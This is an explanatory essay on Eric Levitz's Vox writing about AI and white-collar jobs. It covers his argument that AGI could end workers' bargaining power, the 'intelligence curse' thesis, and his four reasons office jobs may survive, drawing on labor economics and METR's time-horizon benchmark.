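# Eric Levitz on artificial intelligence, jobs and the future of labor

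## Levitz's essays on AI and work, and the economics they use

Eric Levitz is a senior correspondent at the American news site Vox who writes mostly about politics and economic policy. Since November 2025, he has also published essays on how artificial intelligence may affect people who work for a living, especially white-collar workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. He focuses on generative AI systems, which produce text, code, images or sound on request. OpenAI released the best known of these, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Economists, executives and politicians have argued since then about whether such systems will take office jobs, lower their pay, or just make office workers more productive. Levitz has written on more than one side of that argument. In November 2025, he argued that machines able to do all human work could end ordinary people's leverage over elites.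 In March 2026, he gave four reasons why office workers may keep their jobs for the near future.

Levitz came to AI and work from writing about politics. Before Vox he wrote for Intelligencer, the news and politics section of New York Magazine. Bunk, a website that collects writing about American history, has an *Eric Levitz* page with pieces from 2019 to 2021 on the Electoral College, the pandemic and the economic order that might follow it. He was at Vox by May 2024, and WNYC's *Eric Levitz* page lists his appearances on New York public radio to discuss Joe Biden's poll numbers and, later, Donald Trump's tariffs. He relies on economists for most of the labor economics in his essays, since it is outside his field. One earlier interest does carry over, as he was already writing in January 2019 about whether billionaires are compatible with democracy.

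Three of his Vox pieces bear on AI and work.

- November 2025, "The most likely AI apocalypse". Would ordinary people keep any hold over the owners of the machines once the machines could do everyone's work? On *Technology*, Vox's index of its coverage, the subheading warns of "an inescapable trap" for most humans.
- December 2025, *What the public really thinks about AI*. Do Americans hate AI as much as some Democratic strategists believe, and should the party campaign against it? Jobs come in as one of the voters' fears, next to electricity bills and data centers. The strategists whom Levitz discusses in the Vox piece hope that the issue can unite blue-collar and white-collar workers.
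- 5 March 2026, Vox's *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (2026). Does fast progress in AI mean mass layoffs in offices soon? Levitz collects arguments that it need not, while noting that he had "sketched out the case for alarm in past essays".

In these essays, Levitz addresses both whether there will be jobs and what they will pay. A new technology can affect the two differently, though people often conflate them because both get worse in an ordinary recession. The headline of the March essay is about whether there will be jobs, but near the end Levitz concedes that workers who stay employable might earn far less than before. The November essay considers the extreme case, in which nobody needs workers' labor. Workers would then lose more than wages, because their bargaining power, meaning their ability to get better pay, conditions or political concessions, depends on others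 needing their labor.

### The terms

Much of the numerical work on AI and jobs starts from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not mean that a job will disappear. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast and a copywriter who has lost her clients to AI may have the same exposure score. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) cites the best-known estimate, by a team from OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The team found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, combined with software that companies had yet to build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound on what AI could automate, which seems right.

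Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means that the worker becomes more productive at it. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), written by an editor who has run an academic economics journal since the late 1980s, gives an example of each. Telephone switchboard operators lost their work to automation. The editor kept the same job when the internet arrived, but could check more of the articles that authors cited because looking one up no longer required a walk to the library stacks. The distinction is clearer for tasks than for whole jobs. Software that writes a translator's first draft automates the drafting, but it also augments the translator, who now spends the day revising and produces more text than before. Whether translators benefit from this depends on factors that neither term covers.

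One of those things is whether the worker complements the machine, meaning that the two together produce more value than the machine alone. Levitz bases a good part of his March essay on this idea, and translation is his main example. An AI model produces the draft, and a person then fixes idioms that came out too literally, adjusts the tone for the audience and catches errors that could cause legal trouble. The person does not have to be better than the machine at translating. A job can exist as long as the person still adds something to the machine's work, but it may pay well or badly. Suppose that raw machine output is worth $10 a page to a publisher and corrected output is worth $12. The translator is a complement, but the publisher will pay no more than $2 a page for the corrections. If the corrected page is worth $60, because a mistake could end in a lawsuit, the translator can make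 a living from the work.

The opposite of a complement is a substitute. In the higher-inequality future described in the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI substitutes directly for many kinds of labor and drives down wages for many workers. In the better future, AI takes over enough routine work to leave people more time for creative and inventive tasks.

The last term is elastic demand, which means demand that grows more than in proportion when the price falls. If AI makes a service cheaper to produce and customers buy a great deal more of it, the people who produce it may all still be needed. David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Tawil quotes, thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Tawil is less sure about law, because companies might not sue each other twice as often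 if lawyers cost half as much. Levitz has similar doubts about tax advice, compliance audits and contract review. Farming is a warning, because in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries its productivity rose so much faster than demand for food that agricultural employment collapsed.

### What happens when a translator's output doubles

The example of translators comes from Levitz, but the figures here are invented. Suppose 100 translators each produce one page an hour, and customers buy all 100 pages. AI then doubles each translator's output to two pages an hour, and the price of translation falls. The number of translators needed is now half the number of pages sold per hour, so it depends on how many more pages customers want at the lower price.

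| Pages customers buy per hour | Translators needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (50 percent more) | 75 | down a quarter |
| 200 (twice as many) | 100 | none |
| 250 (two and a half times as many) | 125 | up a quarter |

More generally, employment changes by the factor by which sales grow divided by the factor by which output per worker grows. In the first row, demand has grown by half, yet a quarter of the translators are out of work. A report that "demand for translation is booming" could therefore be true in any row of the table.

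Elasticity is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each one percent fall in price, and economists call demand elastic when that number is above 1. If the price falls by half, in step with the saving in labor, the middle row corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, the top row to about 0.6 and the bottom row to about 1.3. If translation agencies keep part of the saving and cut the price by only 30 percent, demand would need an elasticity of nearly 2 for purchases to double and all 100 translators to stay at work.

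Automated checkout, one of Tawil's examples, fails this test badly. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Output per worker has quadrupled, so the shop would have to sell four times as much to need four people again, and customers don't buy four times the groceries because of a new checkout system.

Pay can fall even if the number of jobs doesn't. At the start, a page sells for $30 and, if we ignore every cost but labor, a translator earns $30 an hour. AI doubles output, the price drops to $15, and customers buy 200 pages. There are still 100 translators, and each still earns $30 an hour. But suppose the software is good enough that people with much less training can do the revising, and they will work for $20 an hour. Competition then pushes the price down to $10 a page. If customers want no more than 200 pages even at that price, the market still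 needs 100 translators, but each earns a third less. A table of employment by occupation would look identical in both cases, even if 100 newcomers had replaced all of the original translators. In the second case, customers get twice as much text as they did at the start and spend $2,000 an hour instead of $3,000.

Autor (2024) holds that labor's value comes mainly from expertise, and that a skill pays well when it is useful and few people have it. Levitz makes the same point about programmers. If building software takes only the ability to write instructions in plain English, their bargaining power may plummet even if firms want more software than ever. An early version of this worry appeared within three months of ChatGPT's release, when Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that an economist had moved from forecasting mass replacement to comparing ChatGPT with Uber. Ride-hailing apps did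 not eliminate taxi driving but let far more people do it, and the economist thought ChatGPT might similarly lower wages.

But the gains to newcomers count too. Someone who used to earn $15 an hour in a shop and now earns $20 revising translations is better off. Autor is interested in this possibility and hopes AI will let more workers do expert tasks. He calls the common fear of job loss misplaced, although 75 percent of American adults in a Gallup poll expected AI to mean fewer jobs. The same fall in the price of expertise can lower pay for people already in a profession while letting others enter it. Levitz, whose readers are mostly people already in the professions, writes about the lower pay.

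### Three camps, and where Levitz stands

Tawil sorts the forecasters into three loose groups, the alarmed, the patient and the excited. His paper came out in April 2026, a month after Levitz's March essay, so Levitz did not choose these labels for himself or respond to them.

The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. Tawil breaks their case into three premises, all of which must hold: AI systems will become able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt them quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up for the loss. This group includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks labor itself might become optional for the economy.

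Tawil places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu in the patient camp, which expects the change to take several decades. They doubt that AI will soon manage long, complex work or do it reliably enough to go unchecked, and they think organizations will be slow to reorganize around it regardless. Factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors for electricity.

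The excited camp thinks AI will create more work than it destroys. They expect employers to shift people toward tasks that machines cannot do, customers to spend what they save on other things, and new businesses to hire. But they disagree about whether markets will bring this about unaided. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan trust that they will. Autor and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson think it could happen if institutions push AI toward uses that create jobs, and Autor describes his own hopeful picture as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

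The three camps disagree about how fast capable AI will arrive and spread, and about how strongly it will create new jobs. Levitz's two main essays take different positions on both questions. The November essay is closest to the alarmed camp because it assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks, and asks what follows. But the alarmed camp is making a dated forecast, while Levitz is making a conditional argument about power. If AGI took forty years to arrive, the patient camp would have been right about the timing, but his worry would be just as strong.

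The March essay borrows from every side of the debate. When Levitz points to the lack of AI-driven job loss in the statistics and questions whether progress is exponential, he argues as the patient do. His example of translators, whose market is growing, could have come from Autor. In the closing paragraphs, he concedes a fair amount to the alarmed: a large minority of office workers may not complement AI at all, and even steady, linear progress might be enough to erode the value of the rest over time. That last concession keeps the two essays consistent, because it lets him doubt a collapse by 2027 and still fear the long-run outcome.

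He is not unusual in straddling the camps. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists, all of whom expected AI to raise productivity. On jobs, eight forecast no change, five a net loss and two a net gain. Chandar was one of the five, though he did not expect a "jobs bloodbath". Acemoglu, whom Tawil places in the patient camp, was another, so an economist can expect AI to change work slowly and still expect it to leave fewer jobs. Pay fits the scheme even less well, because the camps disagree mainly about the number of jobs, which is the same whether 100 translators earn $20 an hour or $30.

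## The argument that AGI would end workers' bargaining power

Levitz published "The most likely AI apocalypse" in Vox on 4 November 2025 and took readers' questions on Reddit three days later. In the disaster he describes, the machines work as their owners intend, but most people have nothing left to offer those owners. The argument has five steps.

1. Past automation left people other useful work to do.
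2. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
3. AGI would collapse the market value of human labor.
4. Modern societies became more equal partly because elites needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
5. If elites stopped needing them, oligarchy could become permanent.

Someone could accept the economic argument but reject the political one, for example because they expect voters to tax the machines' owners and share out the money.

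Two centuries of evidence support the claim about past automation. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concedes that average wages and living standards rose throughout that period without lasting mass unemployment. The economics writer Noah Smith similarly argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. But each of those machines did only a few things, so a weaver who lost her work to a power loom could look for a job that no machine could do. AGI as Levitz defines it would also be better than people at the next office job, so the historical record is much weaker evidence about AGI than about narrower machines.

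Levitz's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it leaves out the physical work of plumbers, nurses and cooks. For that work he turns to Anton Korinek, an economist who teaches at the University of Virginia and expects better AI to improve existing robots. *The AI Economy and You* (Frazier, Chandar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Korinek as newly appointed to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. If a robot that can already lift and grip is limited by poor control software, a better program could let it do far more with the same arms. But software alone will not build enough robots to replace the world's manual workers, so physical jobs might outlast office jobs by years. Those jobs might not pay well, since millions of former office workers would be applying for them.

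### Would wages collapse?

People could still be well paid even if AGI were better than them at everything. The usual argument is comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose an hour of computing time can earn $1,000 designing drugs or answer 20 customer letters, while a person can answer two letters an hour and can't design drugs. The AI is ten times faster at letters, but each one it answers costs $50 in lost earnings from drug design. A company would therefore pay a person up to $50 a letter, or $100 an hour, before switching to the AI.

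But the $100 depends on computing time being scarce. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of computing is worth only $10, a letter from the AI costs 50 cents and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, because the person still gives up less than the AI by answering letters, but it only determines who should do which task and doesn't guarantee any minimum pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point with horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. A reply posted under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, so markets can already leave people who are able to work without enough to live well.

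Two papers from outside Levitz's essay model the question mathematically. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily employers can swap people for AGI. If σ is below 1, people and AGI are complements, and more AGI makes people more productive. As σ grows without limit, they become perfect substitutes, and AGI displaces workers directly.

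The cases in between matter a good deal for Levitz. Take σ = 2, ignore everything except the two kinds of labor, and weight them equally. Output is then

Y = (½√H + ½√A)²

where H is human labor and A is AGI labor. The wage is what one more unit of human labor would add to output.

| | A = 1, H = 1 | A = 100, H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 30.25 |
| Human wage | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Human share of income | 50 percent | 9 percent |
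| Output lost if all people stop work | 75 percent | 17 percent |

Wages have risen more than fivefold, yet a general strike that would once have cut output by three quarters would now cut it by about a sixth. *The Future of Work and Capital* associates a σ above 1 with human wages falling relative to AGI's, but in this simplified case only the human share of income falls. Levitz's worry about power therefore doesn't depend on wages collapsing, since people could be much richer than today and still have lost most of their leverage.

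*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models what would happen if AGI completely replaced human workers. In the model, wages rise at first, while AGI complements workers, and then stagnate or collapse as firms replace them, until the owners of AGI hold all economic power. Because the model assumes complete replacement, it is not evidence that complete replacement will happen.

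Lower prices can make up for lower wages. If a person's wage halves while everything she buys becomes 90 percent cheaper, she can buy five times as much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) relies on this kind of effect and on the bottlenecks that remain when machines do most of the work. It concludes that automation could be good for workers only if AI vastly outperforms them. An AI that is barely cheaper than a clerk replaces her but saves customers almost nothing. However, the prices of land and energy, which people need for food and heat, may not fall with the rest.

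Some work might also keep its value because a person does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch, gives the "relational sector", where customers want a human being, as the first candidate for what stays scarce. Customers might still prefer a human waiter or therapist even if a robot served faster or gave better advice. The number of such jobs would depend on who has money to spend on them.

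### The intelligence curse

The political half of Levitz's essay draws on a thesis that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out in a chapter of The Intelligence Curse. They argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people well because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. A state that depends on its citizens' income has reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because these make the citizens more productive. Silicon Valley firms do their programmers' laundry for much the same reason.

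States that live on oil or minerals have less reason to invest in their people, because their money comes out of the ground. They need only enough roads and skilled workers to get the oil or minerals to a port. Political scientists call them rentier states, and call the poor growth and poverty common among them the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on every country that adopts it. Revenue would come from a few AI companies and from whoever owns the chips, land and energy, so spending on people would earn nothing back. They think this curse would be worse than the one from oil, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and because oil runs out.

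The thesis gives them an answer to the argument from relational work. They write that parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but that nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the schools. This is persuasive about schools, which the state pays for. It is less persuasive about waiters, whom a rich owner might hire because she likes being served by people, though a small class of owners can employ only a limited number of them.

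Drago and Laine also address the objection that companies need customers. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* predicts that demand will collapse once workers lose their incomes, which should worry the owners too. Drago and Laine reply that the economy could produce for the owners instead. States want territory, companies want to enrich their shareholders, and a billionaire might want to colonize Mars. Machines can meet all of these wants without anyone having to sell anything to former office workers.

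Elsewhere in the series, *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen", which matches the last step of Levitz's argument. Permanence is the hardest part to support, because oligarchs fall out with each other as well as with the public, and it is not obvious that AGI would prevent this. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the public would no longer be able to force them out.

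### Congo, Norway and Oman

Levitz illustrates the curse by contrasting the Democratic Republic of Congo with Norway. Both are rich in natural resources, but an estimated 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, while Norway has a sovereign wealth fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. He concludes that institutions determine who benefits.

Congo is a less clear example than it seems. Its $24 trillion in minerals is still in the ground and generates no rent, and in the passage that Drago and Laine quote, the World Bank attributes the country's misery to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. A country can also depend on mining because war has destroyed its other industries, in which case the poverty precedes the dependence.

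Drago and Laine's own figures also undermine their proposed test for whether the intelligence curse is taking hold, which is whether a state's sources of revenue have come to look like those of the resource states. They put oil at about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and mining at about a third of Congo's. The two governments treat their people very differently, but the test scores them almost alike, so it can't predict how a government will treat its people.

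The better evidence in their chapter comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Neither country was a democracy, so elections cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

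That would be reassuring if the threat survived AGI, but Levitz, like Drago and Laine, thinks drones and surveillance would weaken it. Conscripts might refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas a ruler with autonomous drones needs the loyalty of only the few people who control them. AI surveillance could also find the organizers before a crowd forms. Here the need for soldiers may matter more than the need for workers, though it is easier to overlook.

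The outlook is better for democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, long before it found oil. However, all of this evidence comes from states that still needed workers. Even Norway gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and no country has yet had to sustain its democracy without needing any of its citizens' labor.

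### Did labor's value bring democracy?

Levitz says only that elites' need for ordinary people was part of the reason for modern equality. The qualification matters because valuable labor has not always brought power. Enslaved people on American cotton plantations produced great wealth for their owners and had no vote, because they weren't free to withhold their work. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe, serfdom faded in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Scarcity gave lords a reason to pay peasants more, but also a reason to stop them from leaving. The outcome depended on law, force and how well the peasants could organize.

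People can also keep power without working. Retired people produce little that employers want, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and medical care, because they vote and because younger workers expect to retire one day. Drago and Laine could answer that taxes on those younger workers pay for the pensions, and that under AGI the money would come from companies with strong reasons to resist. That is a fair point about funding, but it doesn't explain how the companies would overcome opposition from voters.

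This is the weakest step in Levitz's argument. AGI would remove the first of Drago and Laine's two reasons for the powerful to care about people, which is that people generate an economic return. People would still have the vote until somebody took it away or made it meaningless. Wealthy owners could try to do so with campaign money, control of the media or threats to move their data centers abroad. Krugman argues that America is already strongly oligarchic as AI arrives, with wealth more concentrated than in the Gilded Age. If he is right, the owners would already have some of the political power they needed.

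### The case that policy sets pay

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this debate puts too much weight on technology. Since the late 1970s, only the top tenth of American earners have had wage growth close to productivity growth. In a report on AI and the labor market, the institute blames weaker unions, a minimum wage that Congress let erode, and long stretches of high unemployment, whereas many economists used to blame computers.

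The institute argues that changing jobs is hard enough to give employers power over wages. A worker has to search for openings, rearrange child care and perhaps switch health insurance, so her employer can pay her less than she is worth without losing her. Many different wages are therefore compatible with the same number of jobs, and unions and laws help determine which one workers get. This would explain why many studies find that raising the minimum wage has no significant effect on employment. In a fully competitive market, supply and demand would fix a single wage for each level of employment, so when pay falls behind, economists who assume such a market look for a technology that reduced demand. The institute also points to the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and productivity surged, yet most workers got healthy raises because unemployment was very low.

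Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* also argues that workers' bargaining power began to decline decades before AI. Acemoglu gives technology a larger role. According to the summary of Acemoglu (2026) in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, digital technology increased inequality over the past 40 years, though he too thinks policy can change the technology's direction.

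The institute's case is strong as an account of the past, but it is less clear how far it applies to AGI. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour for her employer and would stay for as little as $25. Her union and the law can move her pay within that range, which is what the institute writes about. But suppose a machine can do the same work for $5 an hour. No employer who is free to choose will pay a person more than that, however strong her union is. The union might still win a contract that keeps the machine out, but its members would then depend on that contract surviving competition from firms without one.

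The institute recommends that governments reduce unemployment by raising spending until employers need everyone, and it credits this approach with bringing American unemployment from 6.7 percent in December 2020 to below 4 percent a year later. With AGI, this remedy would have a similar problem, because much of the extra spending would go to machines.

At a May 2026 webinar held by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), its economists described their alarm about AI as "pretty low". They also considered what would happen if they were wrong and AI devalued labor on an unprecedented scale. They concluded that the owners of AI would then gain while everybody else lost, and that "ownership has to be redistributed". That is close to Levitz's view, so the two sides differ mostly over whether AGI is coming.

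### Levitz's remedies

Levitz would begin by steering AI toward augmenting workers, an idea he takes from Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, and by taxing capital and labor equally. To use invented numbers, if a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 a year before tax, and taxes add 25 percent to the worker's cost and 5 percent to the machine's, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $52,500. She then has to produce 19 percent more than the machine to keep her job, a disadvantage that equal taxes would remove.

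In February 2026, after Levitz's essay, Acemoglu, Autor and the economist Simon Johnson gave another reason to prefer augmentation. They argued that a tool that helps an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as the expert catches them, whereas a tool that works alone has to be almost flawless. Nobody, they said, would accept a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass operation. They want government to encourage tools that help experts, as it did with electronic health records, whose use grew from about 10 percent of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade.

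This argument helps to show why Levitz doubts that augmentation alone would be enough once AGI is feasible. Augmentation depends on AI being unreliable enough to need an expert beside it. By his definition, AGI would outperform the expert, leaving her nothing to add, and any firm that kept her on for her own sake would lose business to firms that did not. The tax reform fails for the same reason. If the machine costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, taxing it at the worker's rate raises its cost to $6,250, a tenth of what she costs.

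Levitz also wants more people to own capital, which would give them an income even if their labor were worth nothing. Norway's fund, at $300,000 per person, would yield $12,000 a year at a 4 percent return, which would help but would not replace most salaries in a rich country. An economy with AGI might produce far more to share. The idea has spread since his essay. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in May 2026 directing the state to explore worker ownership and "universal basic capital", according to ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*. Meanwhile, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that AI's training and computing needs have made capital more concentrated.

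Owning shares would protect people only as long as the law upheld their ownership. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a post on a personal blog, imagines an economy in which AI does all the work and points out that the state, which enforces property rights, can also redefine them. A government that no longer needed its citizens could cancel their dividends as easily as their pensions. This makes Levitz's call for stronger democratic institutions more important than his other remedies. The findings on oil and democracy support that call, since the countries that escaped the damage were democratic before the oil money arrived. If he is right about where workers' leverage comes from, workers will find it easiest to win such protections while employers still need their labor.

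## The argument that office workers may keep their jobs

Four months after his essay on AGI, Levitz wrote about what AI will do to office jobs in the next year or two. He was responding to a forecast that AI will make much of America's professional class obsolete and push unemployment to 20 percent by the end of 2027 at the latest, and that it could wipe out virtually all knowledge work within a decade. The reasoning is roughly that AI systems already do part of the work of building better ones, so each advance speeds up the next.

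Forecasts like this were common by then. In the best-known one, an Axios *Behind the Curtain* (2025) interview headlined "A white-collar bloodbath", Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, as Fortune (2026) recalled. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, expected AI to replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months, according to a March article in Fortune (2026). In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay, also carried by Fortune (2026), about a managing partner who found AI as useful as a team of associates. The same month, the financial newsletter Citrini Research published an imaginary memo from June 2028. Quartz quotes its opening, in which unemployment is 10.2 percent and the American stock market is down 38 percent from its peak. Levitz's essay also links to a Vox piece headlined "AI's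 threat to white-collar jobs just got more real".

Levitz answers an extreme version of the forecast. It combines the top of Amodei's range for unemployment with a date near the early end of his range, so someone could reject it and still expect 10 percent unemployment in 2030. Levitz calls the threat "worth taking seriously" and objects mainly to the forecasters' certainty. He gives four reasons for doubt.

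1. The jobs data show few signs of large losses from AI.
2. Office workers can stay valuable without outperforming AI.
3. People want some things done by people.
4. AI progress won't necessarily be exponential.

The jobs data can only describe the effects of the AI that companies have used so far. The rest of Levitz's case is about what happens as AI improves.

### Working alongside the machine

Levitz concedes that many companies would choose AI over the world's most gifted linguist if they could have only one. But they can have both, and he thinks a translator who revises an AI draft still produces better text than the AI does alone. He reports that demand for translation has surged since 2022, while the number of people working in translation has risen in the European Union and changed little in the United States. The American figure supports his argument less than the European one does.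 If sales surged and employment did not, output per translator must have risen about as fast as sales, and slightly higher productivity or slightly lower demand would have reduced employment.

His other case is radiology. AI reads medical images faster than any person and detects some cancers more accurately, but Levitz says that a radiologist working with AI makes better diagnoses than the AI alone. Cheaper scans have also led doctors to order more of them, and radiology employment has risen. In his Fortune piece *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) also uses radiology to warn employers against rushing to replace staff. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, advised people in 2016 to stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later, few if any had lost their jobs to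 it. By Levitz's account, Hinton was at least partly right about the software's abilities, but he was wrong about how hospitals would use it.

However, a radiologist working with an AI beats the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI misreads 50 scans in 1,000. The radiologist catches 20 of those errors but wrongly overrules the AI on 10 other scans, so together they make 40 errors. Then suppose a better AI misreads only 15. If she catches 6 and still wrongly overrules 10, together they make 19 errors, and the hospital would get better diagnoses without her even though she is no worse at her job. Levitz's claim about radiologists could therefore be true in 2026 and false a few years later, and the same goes for translators.

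Economists disagree about how long this kind of work will last. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, quoted in Conversable Economist, argue for tools that help experts and expect collaboration to work better than replacement in most cases. Anthropic researchers, whose work Fortune describes, say companies use AI for much less than it could do, partly because of the need for human review. But they expect this and the other obstacles to be temporary.

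Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, gives a less comfortable example. Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff economists have doctorates or are working toward them. He wrote that if he ran it now and had to choose between 20 of these economists and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Many of his friends and former colleagues objected. His choice is consistent with Levitz's argument, which grants that AI may win when an employer can have only one or the other. A real council could employ five economists and give them all AI, but that would still be 15 fewer jobs, and Furman worries about the people who learn the profession by doing the junior work. It is not clear where future senior economists will come from if AI complements the current ones but replaces their assistants.

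### Work that people want from people

Levitz takes his argument about the "human touch" from the economist Adam Ozimek. Player pianos and recorded music have existed since the late nineteenth century, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. Travelers have been able to book their own trips online for decades, but 67,500 Americans still work as travel agents. People pay yoga instructors when they could follow a video, and pay millions for a painting when a copy would look the same. Levitz also cites his own work, since Vox paid him to write four reasons that ChatGPT could have produced instantly. He had written in his November essay, paraphrased in 112.ua's *AI threatens millions of jobs*, that machines could do many of his duties better than he could.

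These examples are good evidence that some demand for people survives automation, but they don't show how much. Bars that still have a pianist are easier to notice than bars that switched to recordings. Buyers of famous paintings want work by a particular painter, and that demand supports very few painters. Travel agents may not belong on the list. If clients come to them for help with complicated trips, their expertise complements software, and better software could replace that expertise.

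Levitz doesn't expect the human touch to prevent a jobs crisis by itself. Customers rarely care who coded their apps, processed their insurance claims or prepared their tax returns. He expects demand for human workers to last longer in sales, medicine, legal services and entertainment, but even there, much of the work happens out of the customer's sight. Someone going through a divorce may want a human lawyer but not care who searched the bank records, so the lawyer's job would be safe but the paralegal's would not.

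### How METR measures AI's progress

Levitz admits that these arguments may count for little if AI is improving exponentially. He compares such improvement to the spread of a virus. Almost nobody notices when 32 infections become 64, but if the number keeps doubling every two days, it reaches 2.1 million a month later. A lack of layoffs in 2026 and translators' continued ability to improve on AI drafts would then be poor evidence about 2030.

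He replies that claims of exponential progress tend to rest on one benchmark, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

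p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

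Levitz cites a horizon of 14.5 hours for the latest version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That number was already out of date, because METR had corrected a statistical mistake two days before his essay appeared. METR (2026) explained later that month that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the same model at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published the same day as Levitz's essay. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had too few long tasks to test such a capable model properly.

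### Witkin's objections and the replies

Levitz takes his criticisms of METR from Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Witkin first objects that the tasks are too simple. A computer can score all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with anyone else. No model in METR's original 2025 study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messiest half of the tasks, which most resemble real work.

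Levitz reproduces a chart of results on the messiest tasks and says the progress it shows "does not look terribly exponential". But the chart plots success rates, which can't grow exponentially for long because they can't exceed 100 percent.

| Time horizon | Chance of success on the eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 percent |
| 2 hours | 20 percent |
| 4 hours | 33 percent |
| 8 hours | 50 percent |
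| 16 hours | 67 percent |
| 32 hours | 80 percent |

The horizon grows exponentially, doubling in every row, while the success rate rises by 9 to 17 points with each row. The chart is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at messy work, but it provides little evidence about whether they were improving exponentially.

Witkin's criticism of the human completion times is stronger. METR's 140 testers came mainly from its staff's professional networks, and only about three of them successfully completed each task. They often worked outside their specialty. On some problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the testers. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore replace only an hour of an expert's time.

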